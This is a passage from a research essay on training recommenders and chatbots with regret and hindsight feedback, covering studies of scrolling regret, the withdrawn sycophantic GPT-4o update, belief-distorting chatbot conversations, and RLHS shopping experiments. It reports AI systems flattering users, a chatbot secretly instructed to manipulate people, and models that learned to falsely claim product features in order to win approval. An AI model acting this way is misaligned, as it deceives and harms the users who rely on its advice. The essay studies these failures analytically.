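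The best predictor of regret was whether people felt they had spent longer than they intended. That feeling had a correlation of 0.48 with regret, compared with 0.20 for the actual length of the session. When the researchers put both into one model, the coefficients were 0.72 for feeling they had overrun and 0.18 for length. Someone may regret twenty minutes of scrolling before bed but not a two-hour film they meant to watch.

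However, participants judged the overshoot and the regret in the same survey, and a person who already feels bad about a session may decide that it was longer than planned. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the purpose beforehand. They found a much smaller effect, though for a change of activity rather than of time. When people began a session to communicate, their average regret was 2.87 if they did nothing else and 3.02 if they drifted into other activities. Sessions they began to browse social media averaged 3.95, so sticking to a plan did little to prevent regret when the plan was to browse.

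In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, regret correlated only weakly (−0.18) with how meaningful a session felt. A system trained to avoid regret could therefore recommend quite different things from one trained to provide meaning.

### How well can regret be predicted?

Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict, before a session began, whether a person would regret it more than their own median session. They used phone data such as the time of day, recent screen time and switching between apps. For 19 participants, they also had heart rate, movement and skin temperature from a watch.

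For people whose data was not used in training, the model averaged an AUC of 0.536 with phone data, barely better than guessing, and 0.555 with watch data added. After training on part of each person's own data, the model averaged 0.732 and 0.740, but only five participants reached 0.70 with either set of inputs.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. The researchers tested the model on a random 30% of each person's sessions, so it had usually trained on other sessions from the same day. Some of its most useful inputs, such as the previous day's screen time and the day of the week, are the same for every session in a day. The model could therefore score well partly by learning which days had been bad, which wouldn't help it on new days.

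A platform might do better because it knows what the person watched, which Ahmed and colleagues deliberately didn't record. But training on regret would be difficult in a different way. A satisfaction survey covers one video, while regret usually concerns a whole session, and a rating of 6 for an hour of scrolling doesn't identify the videos responsible. Assigning credit for delayed feedback is a general problem in machine learning.

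### Retention as a filter

Companies judge surveys largely by whether they help retention. Meta presents retention gains as the measure of success for each use of its survey model. At the 2024 workshop, several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that at least one of their survey models tracked long-term retention but others did not. They said the result depended on the survey's wording and on how they defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this at the time.

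Companies can also reword a survey question until the answers suit them. Several platforms have tried different wordings to find one whose answers correlated with their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. The company's purpose may have been good, but choosing a question this way teaches a company less about what users want than it appears to.

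There is a reasonable case for the filter. Stray told Hendrix that people who return to a product over months or years are probably getting something out of it. Optimising for retention can also favour better content than optimising for clicks. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook experimentally removed many of its quality protections, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

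A company that ran either experiment for only two weeks, about as long as many tests last, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. Most platforms don't keep a comparison group for longer than a business quarter, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, and many tie employees' performance targets to engagement. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to convince someone that a change that worsens their current metrics will be beneficial in two years.

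Retention is also much easier to measure than satisfaction, because a company can count sessions for every user at almost no cost. Surveys need large samples, since ranking changes typically move broad attitudes such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations with the usual 80% power, a company would need about 157,000 answers in each group. If 2% of people respond, as at Kuaishou, it would have to ask nearly eight million people per group.

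A longer experiment would fix some of these problems, but returning to an app would still not be the same as endorsing the time spent on it. Suppose a company finds that ending the feed after twenty minutes cuts the share of regretted sessions from 40% to 25%, and that people open the app 1% less often. Users might well prefer this on reflection. But that 1% drop would be more than thirty times the gain in sessions that Bakhshi and colleagues counted as a success, and it wouldn't necessarily shrink if the test ran for two years. Similarly, a Hinge user who gives the most favourable answer to "We Met" may be about to delete the app.

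Satisfaction and engagement rose together in the deployments at Meta and Kuaishou, so the two often seem compatible. But companies chose which surveys to keep and write about, and they would be less likely to deploy one that made people more satisfied while reducing their visits. The published results therefore can't show how often satisfaction and engagement conflict.

Adding a survey term to the score also leaves out the option of recommending nothing, because it only changes which video comes next. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a rule for suggesting outings that includes this option. They define regret as the value of the best available activity minus the value of the recommended one, and let the system make a suggestion only if the expected difference is small enough. They tested the rule on simulated travellers,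 for whom they could compare every option. No video feed includes sleep among its candidates, although sleep is probably the best available activity for a person scrolling at one in the morning.

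## Do chatbot users change their verdict after acting on the advice?

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the new version endorsed harmful and delusional statements, and OpenAI withdrew it four days later. In its withdrawal notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

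A few days later OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. The company considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believed that the update's changes together had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, and that this signal had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy.

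OpenAI also looks at thumbs ratings when it tests a new model on a small number of users before release. Some expert testers thought this version seemed slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company launched it because users rated it favourably. A test that counts thumbs-ups is unlikely to detect that a model has learned to earn them through flattery.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) also found that people can be unenthusiastic about an assistant that disagrees with them. They randomly assigned about 400 people to four versions of the same assistant: one instructed to put accuracy before agreement, two instructed to be agreeable, and one with no special instructions. In a separate test in which a user kept pushing a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most agreeable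 one 8.7%. Participants nevertheless found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the agreeable versions significantly above the ordinary one, though.

OpenAI said after the withdrawal that it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That makes sense if people come to think less of flattering advice, but the episode doesn't show that they do, because the users who complained may not have been the ones who pressed thumbs-up.

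### Ratings from people who regretted what they did

Some people return to a conversation to tell the chatbot how its advice worked out. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found such cases while searching conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, a chatbot might agree that a user's colleagues are spying on him, declare someone's partner "toxic", or write every message a user sends to someone he is dating. Another copy of Claude graded the risk in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

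Anthropic estimates that severe risk was rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. However, about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues then graded more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in risky conversations with the share in all rated conversations. They looked separately at conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

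| What the chatbot may have distorted | Thumbs-ups when the risk was moderate or severe | Thumbs-ups when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

The results for actions look like a change of verdict. People seem to like having a chatbot tell them exactly what to write to an ex-partner, but to like it much less after they have sent the message. Some told Claude "I regretted it instantly" or "it wasn't me", and others said they should have listened to their own intuition.

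But Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and did not track whether any user's rating changed from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down. The low ratings also result partly from how they identified these cases. They looked for regret, among other signs, so the group was bound to contain many unhappy users. They would not have counted a user who sent a message Claude had written and was delighted by the reply. The finding therefore shows only that users who express regret in a conversation tend to rate it badly, not how often people who act on a chatbot's advice regret it.

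The results for beliefs are more troubling for training on hindsight labels. Users who had adopted false beliefs cancelled subscriptions, confronted people and ended relationships. Some lost money or damaged their health, yet most went on believing, and they rated their conversations above average. A man who breaks with his family because a chatbot wrongly convinced him they were spying on him may be grateful to it, and may still rate it highly a year later for the same reason. His later rating is no better than his first unless he discovers the mistake in between. A similar problem arises if the chatbot has changed what he wants.

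Throughout the study, the researchers saw only single conversations, so they missed anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude, or told it in a new conversation. The ratings came from people who chose to give them, and Anthropic warns that they probably over-represent very good and very bad experiences. The automated grades were within one level of human grades more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. It counts "mild" and "moderate" as agreement, although the comparison of ratings depended on telling them apart.

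A model also doesn't necessarily pick up a preference directly from users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit risky answers, had a Claude model produce 32 answers to each, and picked the best with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The share of risky answers among its picks changed little when it had more answers to choose from. So it didn't favour these answers the way users apparently did, but it didn't reliably select against them either.

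### Asking the same person twice

The most direct way to find out whether people change their verdict is to ask them the same question again. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a browser extension called BITE. When someone talked to a chatbot about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, BITE prompted them to rate the answer on five-point scales. It then checked the emails they opened in Gmail. If an email was about the same topic, and more than half of all the different words in the email and the conversation appeared in both, BITE showed them the conversation and prompted them for a new rating.

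A hotel's confirmation email, for instance, might prompt someone to re-rate a chatbot's holiday advice. This is a clever way to reach people at a relevant moment, but the email doesn't prove that they followed the advice, because they may have booked a hotel the chatbot never mentioned.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours after the first rating. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if ratings had no real tendency to change.

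| Question | Ratings that rose | Ratings that fell | Average change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 | above .1 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 | .045 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 | above .1 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 | .068 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 | .083 |

Every average got worse, which for harmfulness means a higher score. Only the change in trust was statistically significant at the .05 level. If nothing had really changed and the five tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance of at least one significant result.

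The bigger problem is that 71 pairs of ratings from eight people contain much less information than 71 pairs from 71 people. One sceptical participant who lowers every rating could produce a good part of the pattern. A standard approximation for the number of independent ratings that a sample is worth is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of ratings, m is the number per person and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people. Here n is 71 and m is about 9. If ρ were 0.5, the sample would be worth about 14 independent ratings. This may be why the p-value for clarity is as high as .068 when all 29 changes went the same way. If those changes had been independent, the result could hardly have been due to chance, so the researchers may have compared averages for each person.

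BITE therefore works as a method, but its results are weak evidence about chatbot users in general, because about 69% of the conversations concerned homework and very few were about careers or relationships. Two days may be enough for a user to find out that a homework answer was wrong, but not to find out whether changing jobs was wise.

The interviews are more informative about why people changed their minds. One participant confidently emailed colleagues ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy, then lowered her rating when one of them replied that the policy had been repealed. Another read several papers after discussing a school project and raised his ratings for relevance and accuracy. Both learned facts they could have learned before acting. A third said the repeated surveys had made her notice how readily the chatbot agreed with her, so being in the study may have caused some of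 the lost trust.

A convincing version of this study wouldn't need a huge sample. If changes in a five-point rating have a standard deviation of one point, about 200 people who each re-rate one conversation would give an 80% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.2 points. Randomly assigning people to re-rate after either a day or two months would help separate the effect of what happened in the meantime from the effect of being asked again.

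People may also change their verdict within minutes if they learn something important about the adviser. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, published October 2026), 488 people asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as taking big risks with their money. About half saw warnings during the conversation that pointed out manipulative tactics and hidden incentives. The others saw an ordinary chat window.

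Afterwards, everyone rated how accurate, well-rounded, biased and helpful the advice was, and said whether they planned to act on it. The researchers then revealed the chatbot's hidden aim and asked the same five questions again. Opinions of the advice worsened in both groups. On three of the five questions, they worsened more among people who had seen no warnings, probably because more of the disclosure was new to them.

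The second ratings are hindsight labels based on disclosure, and what participants learned was relevant. If an adviser is trying to talk you into a risky investment, you should doubt its claim that the investment is safe. But because the researchers had just told them that the chatbot had set out to manipulate them, some participants may have marked down even its sound advice, or given the answers they thought the researchers expected.

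Even after both groups knew about the hidden aim, people who had seen no warnings rated the advice higher than people who had been warned along the way, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations depending on the question. Their first impression may have persisted, or they may have received more persuasive advice, because the chatbot had instructions to back off when a participant resisted. Either way, a developer who collects labels through disclosure should probably expect them to depend on when people learn the facts as well as on which facts they learn.

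### Following advice without feeling better

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial by the UK government's AI Security Institute, with a follow-up after two to three weeks. The 2,302 participants were broadly representative of the UK population. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The model was a version from May 2024, not the update that OpenAI withdrew. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, which is unusually high.

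Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had received advice about their hobbies. People weren't much more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. These figures are self-reported, and some people may have exaggerated to seem cooperative, but they suggest that many users act on a chatbot's advice and so have consequences to judge.

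The researchers measured well-being by combining questionnaires on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and relationships. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, probably because problems are less pleasant to talk about than hobbies. The difference had disappeared by the follow-up, when the estimate was −0.02 on the combined scale, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. A large lasting benefit over the control conversation is therefore unlikely.

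People's well-being after following advice doesn't show whether they later thought the advice was bad. Advice to see a doctor about a lump can make someone miserable for a month, and they may still judge it to be very good advice. Even excellent advice on one problem may affect too small a part of someone's life to change a broad measure of how they are doing.

The trial asked one question about the advice itself: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" Answers were about the same whether people had discussed a problem or a hobby. In both groups, people who had followed the advice gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not. Following a chatbot's advice could help, even when the advice is about a hobby. It could also be that people follow the advice they like best, or that those who were already motivated to change both followed it and felt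 better.

Participants followed the chatbot's advice slightly more often when it had access to their personal details (77.7% compared with 73.6%). Those who followed it also rated its effect on their feelings a little higher. Their well-being at the follow-up was slightly better than that of people who received less personal advice, but no better than the control group's.

The question about feeling better is closer to a hindsight label than the well-being score is, but it leaves out much of what a person might value in advice. A developer would learn more by asking, "Knowing what you know now, would you want the chatbot to give you the same advice?"

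Luettgau and colleagues also asked people to rate the advice right after the conversation, but with different questions, such as how concrete it was and whether they intended to follow it. The trial therefore can't show how many people changed their verdict. If it had repeated a single question, with nearly 2,200 people answering both times, it could have detected an average change as small as about 0.06 points, under the same assumptions as before.

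### Two weeks without an assistant

None of these users could compare the chatbot's help with what they would have done without it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a trial that let people experience part of that alternative. The trial randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked the websites of 36 assistants and checked whether participants were using ChatGPT on other devices.

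Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group that abstained from AI for two weeks than in the comparison group. The abstainers also reported more in-person contact, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they usually got from AI, such as recipes or ideas for work. Two weeks after the trial, when they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. They also reported feeling more competent and more in control of their own choices. Abstaining had no significant effect on their emotional state or broader well-being.

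Most participants used ChatGPT mainly to get things done, and few of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Few participants would probably have said, right after getting a recipe, that the chatbot had made them lonelier. As with short videos, ratings of single items can miss an effect that builds up over hundreds of them, and rating the same answer later might not help. People could notice this effect more easily by changing the habit than by thinking harder about any one conversation.

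At the follow-up, people who had abstained for two weeks also reported using AI less than the comparison group did, but among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was not significant. The lower reported use could reflect a considered verdict, since these people had tried life with and without an assistant, like John Stuart Mill's competent judges. They may also have lost the habit, or wanted to seem consistent after accepting $80 to abstain.

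The researchers recruited only people who were willing to give up their assistants for $40 a week, which excluded those who valued them most. Dropout also differed between the groups. About 86% of the two-week group completed the survey at the end of the trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this and got similar estimates, but they could only use what they knew about the people who left.

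Zhao and colleagues report no ratings of advice that participants had received before the trial. A future trial could add them with little extra work. For example, a woman who has just asked a colleague how to word a difficult email could look back at the version ChatGPT wrote for her last month and compare the two kinds of help from experience.

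## How does training on simulated hindsight work, and what did it achieve?

Asking users again takes weeks, and some of them have to act on bad advice before the developer learns it was bad. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) avoids both problems by training on simulated hindsight. Liang and colleagues introduced it in 2025 and tested it mainly on chatbots that help people shop.

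### From a conversation to a training label

In one of their scenarios, a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose among three. The chatbot has a description of each television. The customer sees at most the prices and has to ask about everything else. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, and each training label takes four steps:

1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbot about the televisions.
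2. It reasons in writing about what it has heard, then buys one of the three or leaves with nothing.
3. A model simulates the consequence, for instance that the television turns out not to have 8K resolution.
4. The customer goes through the same steps at a second store, whose chatbot answered differently, and picks the store that served it better.

The developer then fine-tunes the chatbot on these picks using either direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from them directly, or proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the chatbot in small steps towards answers that score highly on a reward model trained on the picks.

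Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 picks for each of two small chatbots, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. For comparison, they trained other copies on picks that the simulated customer made before learning the consequence. They call this version RLHF, although no person rated anything in either version. The same model gave the ratings in both, so only the hindsight differs.

There were two kinds of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the television it bought, as a real customer would. With oracle hindsight, it learns about all three televisions.

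### Why an imperfect simulator might be good enough

To measure how good a purchase really was, Liang and colleagues use a score called true utility. Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Any other purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Suppose the customer needs 8K resolution:

| Purchase | Price | Has 8K | True utility |
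|---|---|---|---|
| A | $600 | No | −1 |
| B | $900 | Yes | 900/900 = 1 |
| C | $1,200 | Yes | 900/1,200 = 0.75 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 |

The chatbot falsely tells the customer that A has 8K resolution, and she is 90% sure of this. If it were true, A would be the cheapest suitable television and would score 1, so she expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. She would also have expected 0.8 if the chatbot had truthfully recommended B and she had trusted it just as much. Her rating at this point can't favour the truth, and it will probably favour the false claim because she thinks she has saved $300.

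The 0.8 is a foresight value, the utility a person expects given what she believes after the conversation. Let s be the true state of the world, here which televisions have 8K, and let z be her state of mind. If EU(s, z) is the utility she would get on average by acting on z in state s, then

Foresight value = Σ b(s | z) × EU(s, z)

Expected hindsight value = Σ P(s) × EU(s, z),

where both sums run over the possible states, b is her belief and P is the simulator's. EU averages over the ways events could unfold. The hindsight value of any one of them is the sum of the rewards she receives over the N steps after the conversation, with later rewards counting for less:

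r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᴺr_N, with γ between 0 and 1.

The chatbot can raise the foresight value by changing b, but this makes nobody better off. It can't change P as long as the simulator doesn't see the conversation, so training on hindsight doesn't reward it for raising false hopes.

This argument holds even if the simulator makes many mistakes. Suppose it gets a television's resolution right only 80% of the time, whatever the chatbot said. The false claim about A then gets an average reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, and the honest advice to buy B gets 0.6. If the simulator is right only half the time, both average 0 and training teaches the chatbot nothing. If it is wrong more often than right, training favours the false claim about A.

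So the simulator needs to be right more often than wrong about whatever distinguishes the options, and its errors need to be fairly random. If it wrongly assumes that every television of a certain brand has 8K resolution, the chatbot can learn to recommend that brand. Customers would then get the wrong television even though the chatbot hadn't manipulated anyone's forecast, since the simulator would have made the same mistake without the conversation.

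The evaluator reads the conversation as well as the outcome, so a chatbot could still get a better rating by being charming. This probably matters little when the outcome is a missing feature, but it could matter more when the outcome is harder to judge, such as a year in a tolerable job.

### What the proof assumes

In an appendix, Liang and colleagues prove a narrower result, about how far ahead the evaluator needs to see. They assume that the reward at each step lies between a minimum and a maximum, that γ is below 1, and that the evaluator compares outcomes according to the usual formula for preferences in RLHF, in which a larger difference in utility makes the better option more likely to win. An evaluator who sees N steps then misjudges the difference between two options by at most

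γᴺ⁺¹ × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

This bound shrinks towards zero as N grows. As a share of the largest possible difference, it is γᴺ⁺¹. If a person discounts the future by 10% a month, a 12-month simulation can miss up to 25% of that difference, and a 36-month simulation only 2%. At 1% a month, a 12-month simulation can miss up to 88%. The guarantee is therefore weak for a decision like changing careers unless the simulation covers many years.

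The bound has no term for errors in the simulated events, so the case for imperfect simulators rests on the independence argument and on experiments. The proof also assumes that, apart from random noise, the evaluator's choices depend only on how good the outcomes are, which leaves out problems such as outcome bias. It assumes the person's preferences stay fixed too, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that changes what she wants.

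### Simulated and real shoppers

These are the results for Llama-2-7B, tested on simulated customers. Ratings are rescaled so that the highest possible is 1.

| Training | Average rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight from a weaker simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

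Customers score below zero only if they buy a television, or another product, without the feature they needed, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of them did this. Their ratings were still almost perfect. Hindsight training raised the average above zero, but it stayed far below the score of 1 for the best purchase.

In the last row, the chatbot's own small model simulated the consequences in place of the 70B model. It was less accurate, but most of the benefit remained. This is the best direct evidence that the training can still help when the simulator makes mistakes, although it covers only mistakes about product features.

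*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, examined what Llama-3-8B told customers about the cheapest product before and after training on immediate ratings. When the product lacked a particular feature, the chatbot claimed it had the feature 12% of the time before training and 68% afterwards. When the description didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 21% to 85%. The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These had not become much less accurate, so the model seems to have stopped reporting information it still had.

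Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people recruited online, using ten shopping scenarios. For each scenario, ten people used the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and ten used the one trained on partial hindsight. Participants chose which questions to ask, read answers the chatbot had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service, and then buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service again, and buyers could return the product. Each return counted as regret.

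| | Immediate ratings (RLHF) | Simulated hindsight (RLHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People's immediate ratings of the two chatbots were almost equal, but their second ratings differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. The first rating predicted true utility only among people who used the RLHS chatbot. Because the study assigned people at random and asked each of them the same question twice, it shows more clearly than the studies of ordinary chatbot users that immediate approval can hide a large difference in the quality of advice.

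The statistical tests treat the 200 participants as independent, even though they shared ten scenarios. RLHS did better fairly consistently across those scenarios, so the result would probably hold for other purchases of this kind.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

The July 2026 version of the paper adds simulated restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, with similar results. Both simulations share the shop's structure of three price levels, eight features per option, and a chatbot with information the customer lacks.

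Shopping practice also affected how the chatbots did on unrelated tests. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on HaluEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model can tell if an answer contains made-up information. On ordinary questions, the model was right 57% of the time before any shopping practice, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after RLHS. The benefit of RLHS here was mostly that it avoided the harm done by training on immediate ratings.

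RLHS improved on the original model in other tests. In TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, average accuracy on four hallucination tasks rose from 44% to 50%, and refusals to give out private email addresses rose from 62% to 71%. Sycophancy, measured by how much the model's answers shift with the user's stated preference, fell slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667. The model trained on immediate ratings scored 0.700.

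A plausible explanation is that the chatbot learned a general habit of admitting that something is "not specified", which would help it avoid making up facts and perhaps help with private information. None of these tests measures whether anyone was glad they followed the model's advice.

### What the shoppers learned in hindsight

In the human study, hindsight meant learning only whether the product met a requirement the researchers had assigned, such as 8K resolution. Participants never used the product, so they couldn't discover later that 8K makes no visible difference from the sofa, or that they should have spent the money on a holiday. Because the purchase was imaginary and returns were free, the regret rate measures how many people would undo a mistake rather than how bad they felt.

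A developer who knows whether a television has 8K could instead reward the chatbot for describing it correctly. The instructions for the simulated customer's satisfaction ratings came close to this, reserving the lowest score for misleading or incorrect information and the highest for accurate and helpful information. Comparing RLHS with direct fact-checking would show how much the simulated consequences contribute, but Liang and colleagues compared it only with training on immediate ratings. If simulated hindsight works, it could be most useful for claims such as "you'll enjoy working there", which are harder to fact-check.

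Even in the shop, partial hindsight could miss a better option because it covers only the product bought. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The model trained on immediate ratings recommended the cheapest dishwasher, at $584, and falsely said it had adjustable racks. The model trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and called it the only option that qualified, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the $950 dishwasher, which scores 770/950, or 0.81. With partial hindsight, she would have been satisfied and never have learned about the cheaper one, which oracle hindsight would have revealed. For someone who changed jobs, oracle hindsight would require simulating the year she would have had in her old job.

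Liang and colleagues also checked whether the simulated customer judged as people do. Thirty people went through each of ten scenarios from the training set, visiting both stores. The model picked the same store as the majority in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate of about 70%. Comparing the model with a majority also hides disagreement. If 18 of the 30 people preferred the first store, the model's choice of that store counted as a match, although 12 people disagreed. And the participants apparently chose between the stores without learning how their purchases had turned out, so the check is better evidence about the model's immediate judgments than about its verdicts in hindsight.

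The chatbots were much smaller than today's leading ones, and nothing in their training counteracted the effects of immediate ratings. Large developers combine several reward signals, so immediate ratings may do less harm to their models, though the withdrawn GPT-4o update suggests they can still do some.

### Would a simulator know how people will feel?

In the job offer example, a simulator could predict from maps and timetables that the woman's commute will take 70 minutes, but to produce a useful verdict it also has to predict how much she will mind the commute.

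As with people's own forecasts, the danger is an error that affects one option more than the other. Suppose that, on reflection, staying in her old job is worth 0.2 to her and moving −0.1. If the simulator underestimates the misery of commuting and so overrates moving by 0.4, moving scores 0.3 and the chatbot learns to recommend it. Hiding the conversation from the simulator doesn't help, because the error comes from its assumptions about people.

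There is some evidence that language models make errors of this kind. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked ten models to rate how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. People doing the same task rated gains and losses as about equally intense, but eight of the nine models trained to follow instructions rated gains as more intense. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway from zero to the bottom. An evaluator that reacted to life events this way would rate an even chance of a large gain or an equally large loss at about a quarter of the maximum, where people would rate it near zero. A chatbot trained on such ratings would learn to recommend too many risks.

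That result doesn't transfer directly. The models rated feelings in the first person rather than predicting a user's. Their choices between gambles also mostly lacked the asymmetry, and in the two models that Marks and Vollberg tested further, it disappeared or reversed when the model rated many outcomes in one prompt. RLHS asks the evaluator to compare two stores in one prompt, which may also help remove the asymmetry. Still, developers have reason to worry if the layout of a prompt can change whether a model shows it.

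A deeper problem is that models learn from a great deal of writing in which people predict how they will feel. If people overestimate how long a disappointment will last, a model may too, and its simulated hindsight would then be a human forecast in the past tense. But people also write about what happened afterwards, in diaries, reviews and advice forums, so a model might do better than a person imagining the outcome. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

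Jia, Sharma and colleagues came fairly close to testing it in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026). They gave language models people's background details and earlier answers from a long-running Dutch survey, and had the models predict the same people's answers from 2023 onwards. On the survey's regular questions, GPT-5.4 got 48% of answers exactly right without any information about the person, 51% with background details and 53% with earlier answers as well. The best model reached 54%. The models predicted the overall distribution of answers much better than individuals' answers.

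For some purposes the distribution is enough. If most people who take jobs with long commutes end up unhappy, a reward model can learn this without knowing who will be the exception. But the personas were weakest on questions that depend on lived experience and self-assessment, such as social life and leisure, and at simulating people with unusual patterns of answers. Verdicts on personal advice also depend on lived experience, and people with unusual needs may gain the most from advice that fits them.

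Richer information can make simulations considerably more accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, who built simulations of individuals from interviews. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, these simulations reached 83% accuracy, compared with 74% for those given only demographic facts. These figures are relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers, so they can't be compared with the 54%. Accuracy was only 66% in economic games, where people have to make choices.

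Both projects predict people's answers to questionnaires, not their verdicts on decisions they have made. A simulator of the woman's year would also have to model how she adapts over time. According to *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026), simulated users still capture long-term adaptation poorly, as well as rare failures with serious consequences.

### How well do simulated users rate a service?

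A model's ratings are easier to check than its predictions of how someone will feel a year later, because a person can rate the same conversation. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers of an airline or an online shop and then rate the AI agent that served them. They compared these people with 31 simulated users.

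GPT-5.1, whose ratings they examined most closely, was more generous than people on most questions. On scales of three to five options, it rated the agent 1.11 points higher for seeming human and 0.83 points higher for whether the customer would use it again. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task. Raising every rating by the same amount would do no harm in training. But simulated users were positive about nearly everything, while people's ratings varied more, so the gap between the ratings for good and bad service may have shrunk too. Outside OpenAI's models, more capable models weren't reliably more realistic. A developer therefore can't count on the next generation of models to fix the problem, although Liang and colleagues expect better models to make better-grounded simulations.

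Simulated users also behave differently from people before they rate anything. They are politer, give more details at once and complain less. With most general-purpose simulators, the agent completed more tasks than it did with people, up to 78% compared with 64%. In RLHS, the simulated customer's questions and choices determine which consequences follow, so if that customer always asks about the feature it needs, the simulation will never include what happens to customers who forget to ask.

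Models seem to do best when they have something definite to judge. In *AutoSim* (2026), a simulator for testing search systems agreed with professional assessors about which passages were relevant. But when it played the searcher, its messages averaged 37.5 words, compared with 12.8 for real users. Checking whether a television meets a requirement is more like judging relevance than writing a searcher's messages, which may be why the simulated customer matched people so well in the shop.

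### Training against a simulated person

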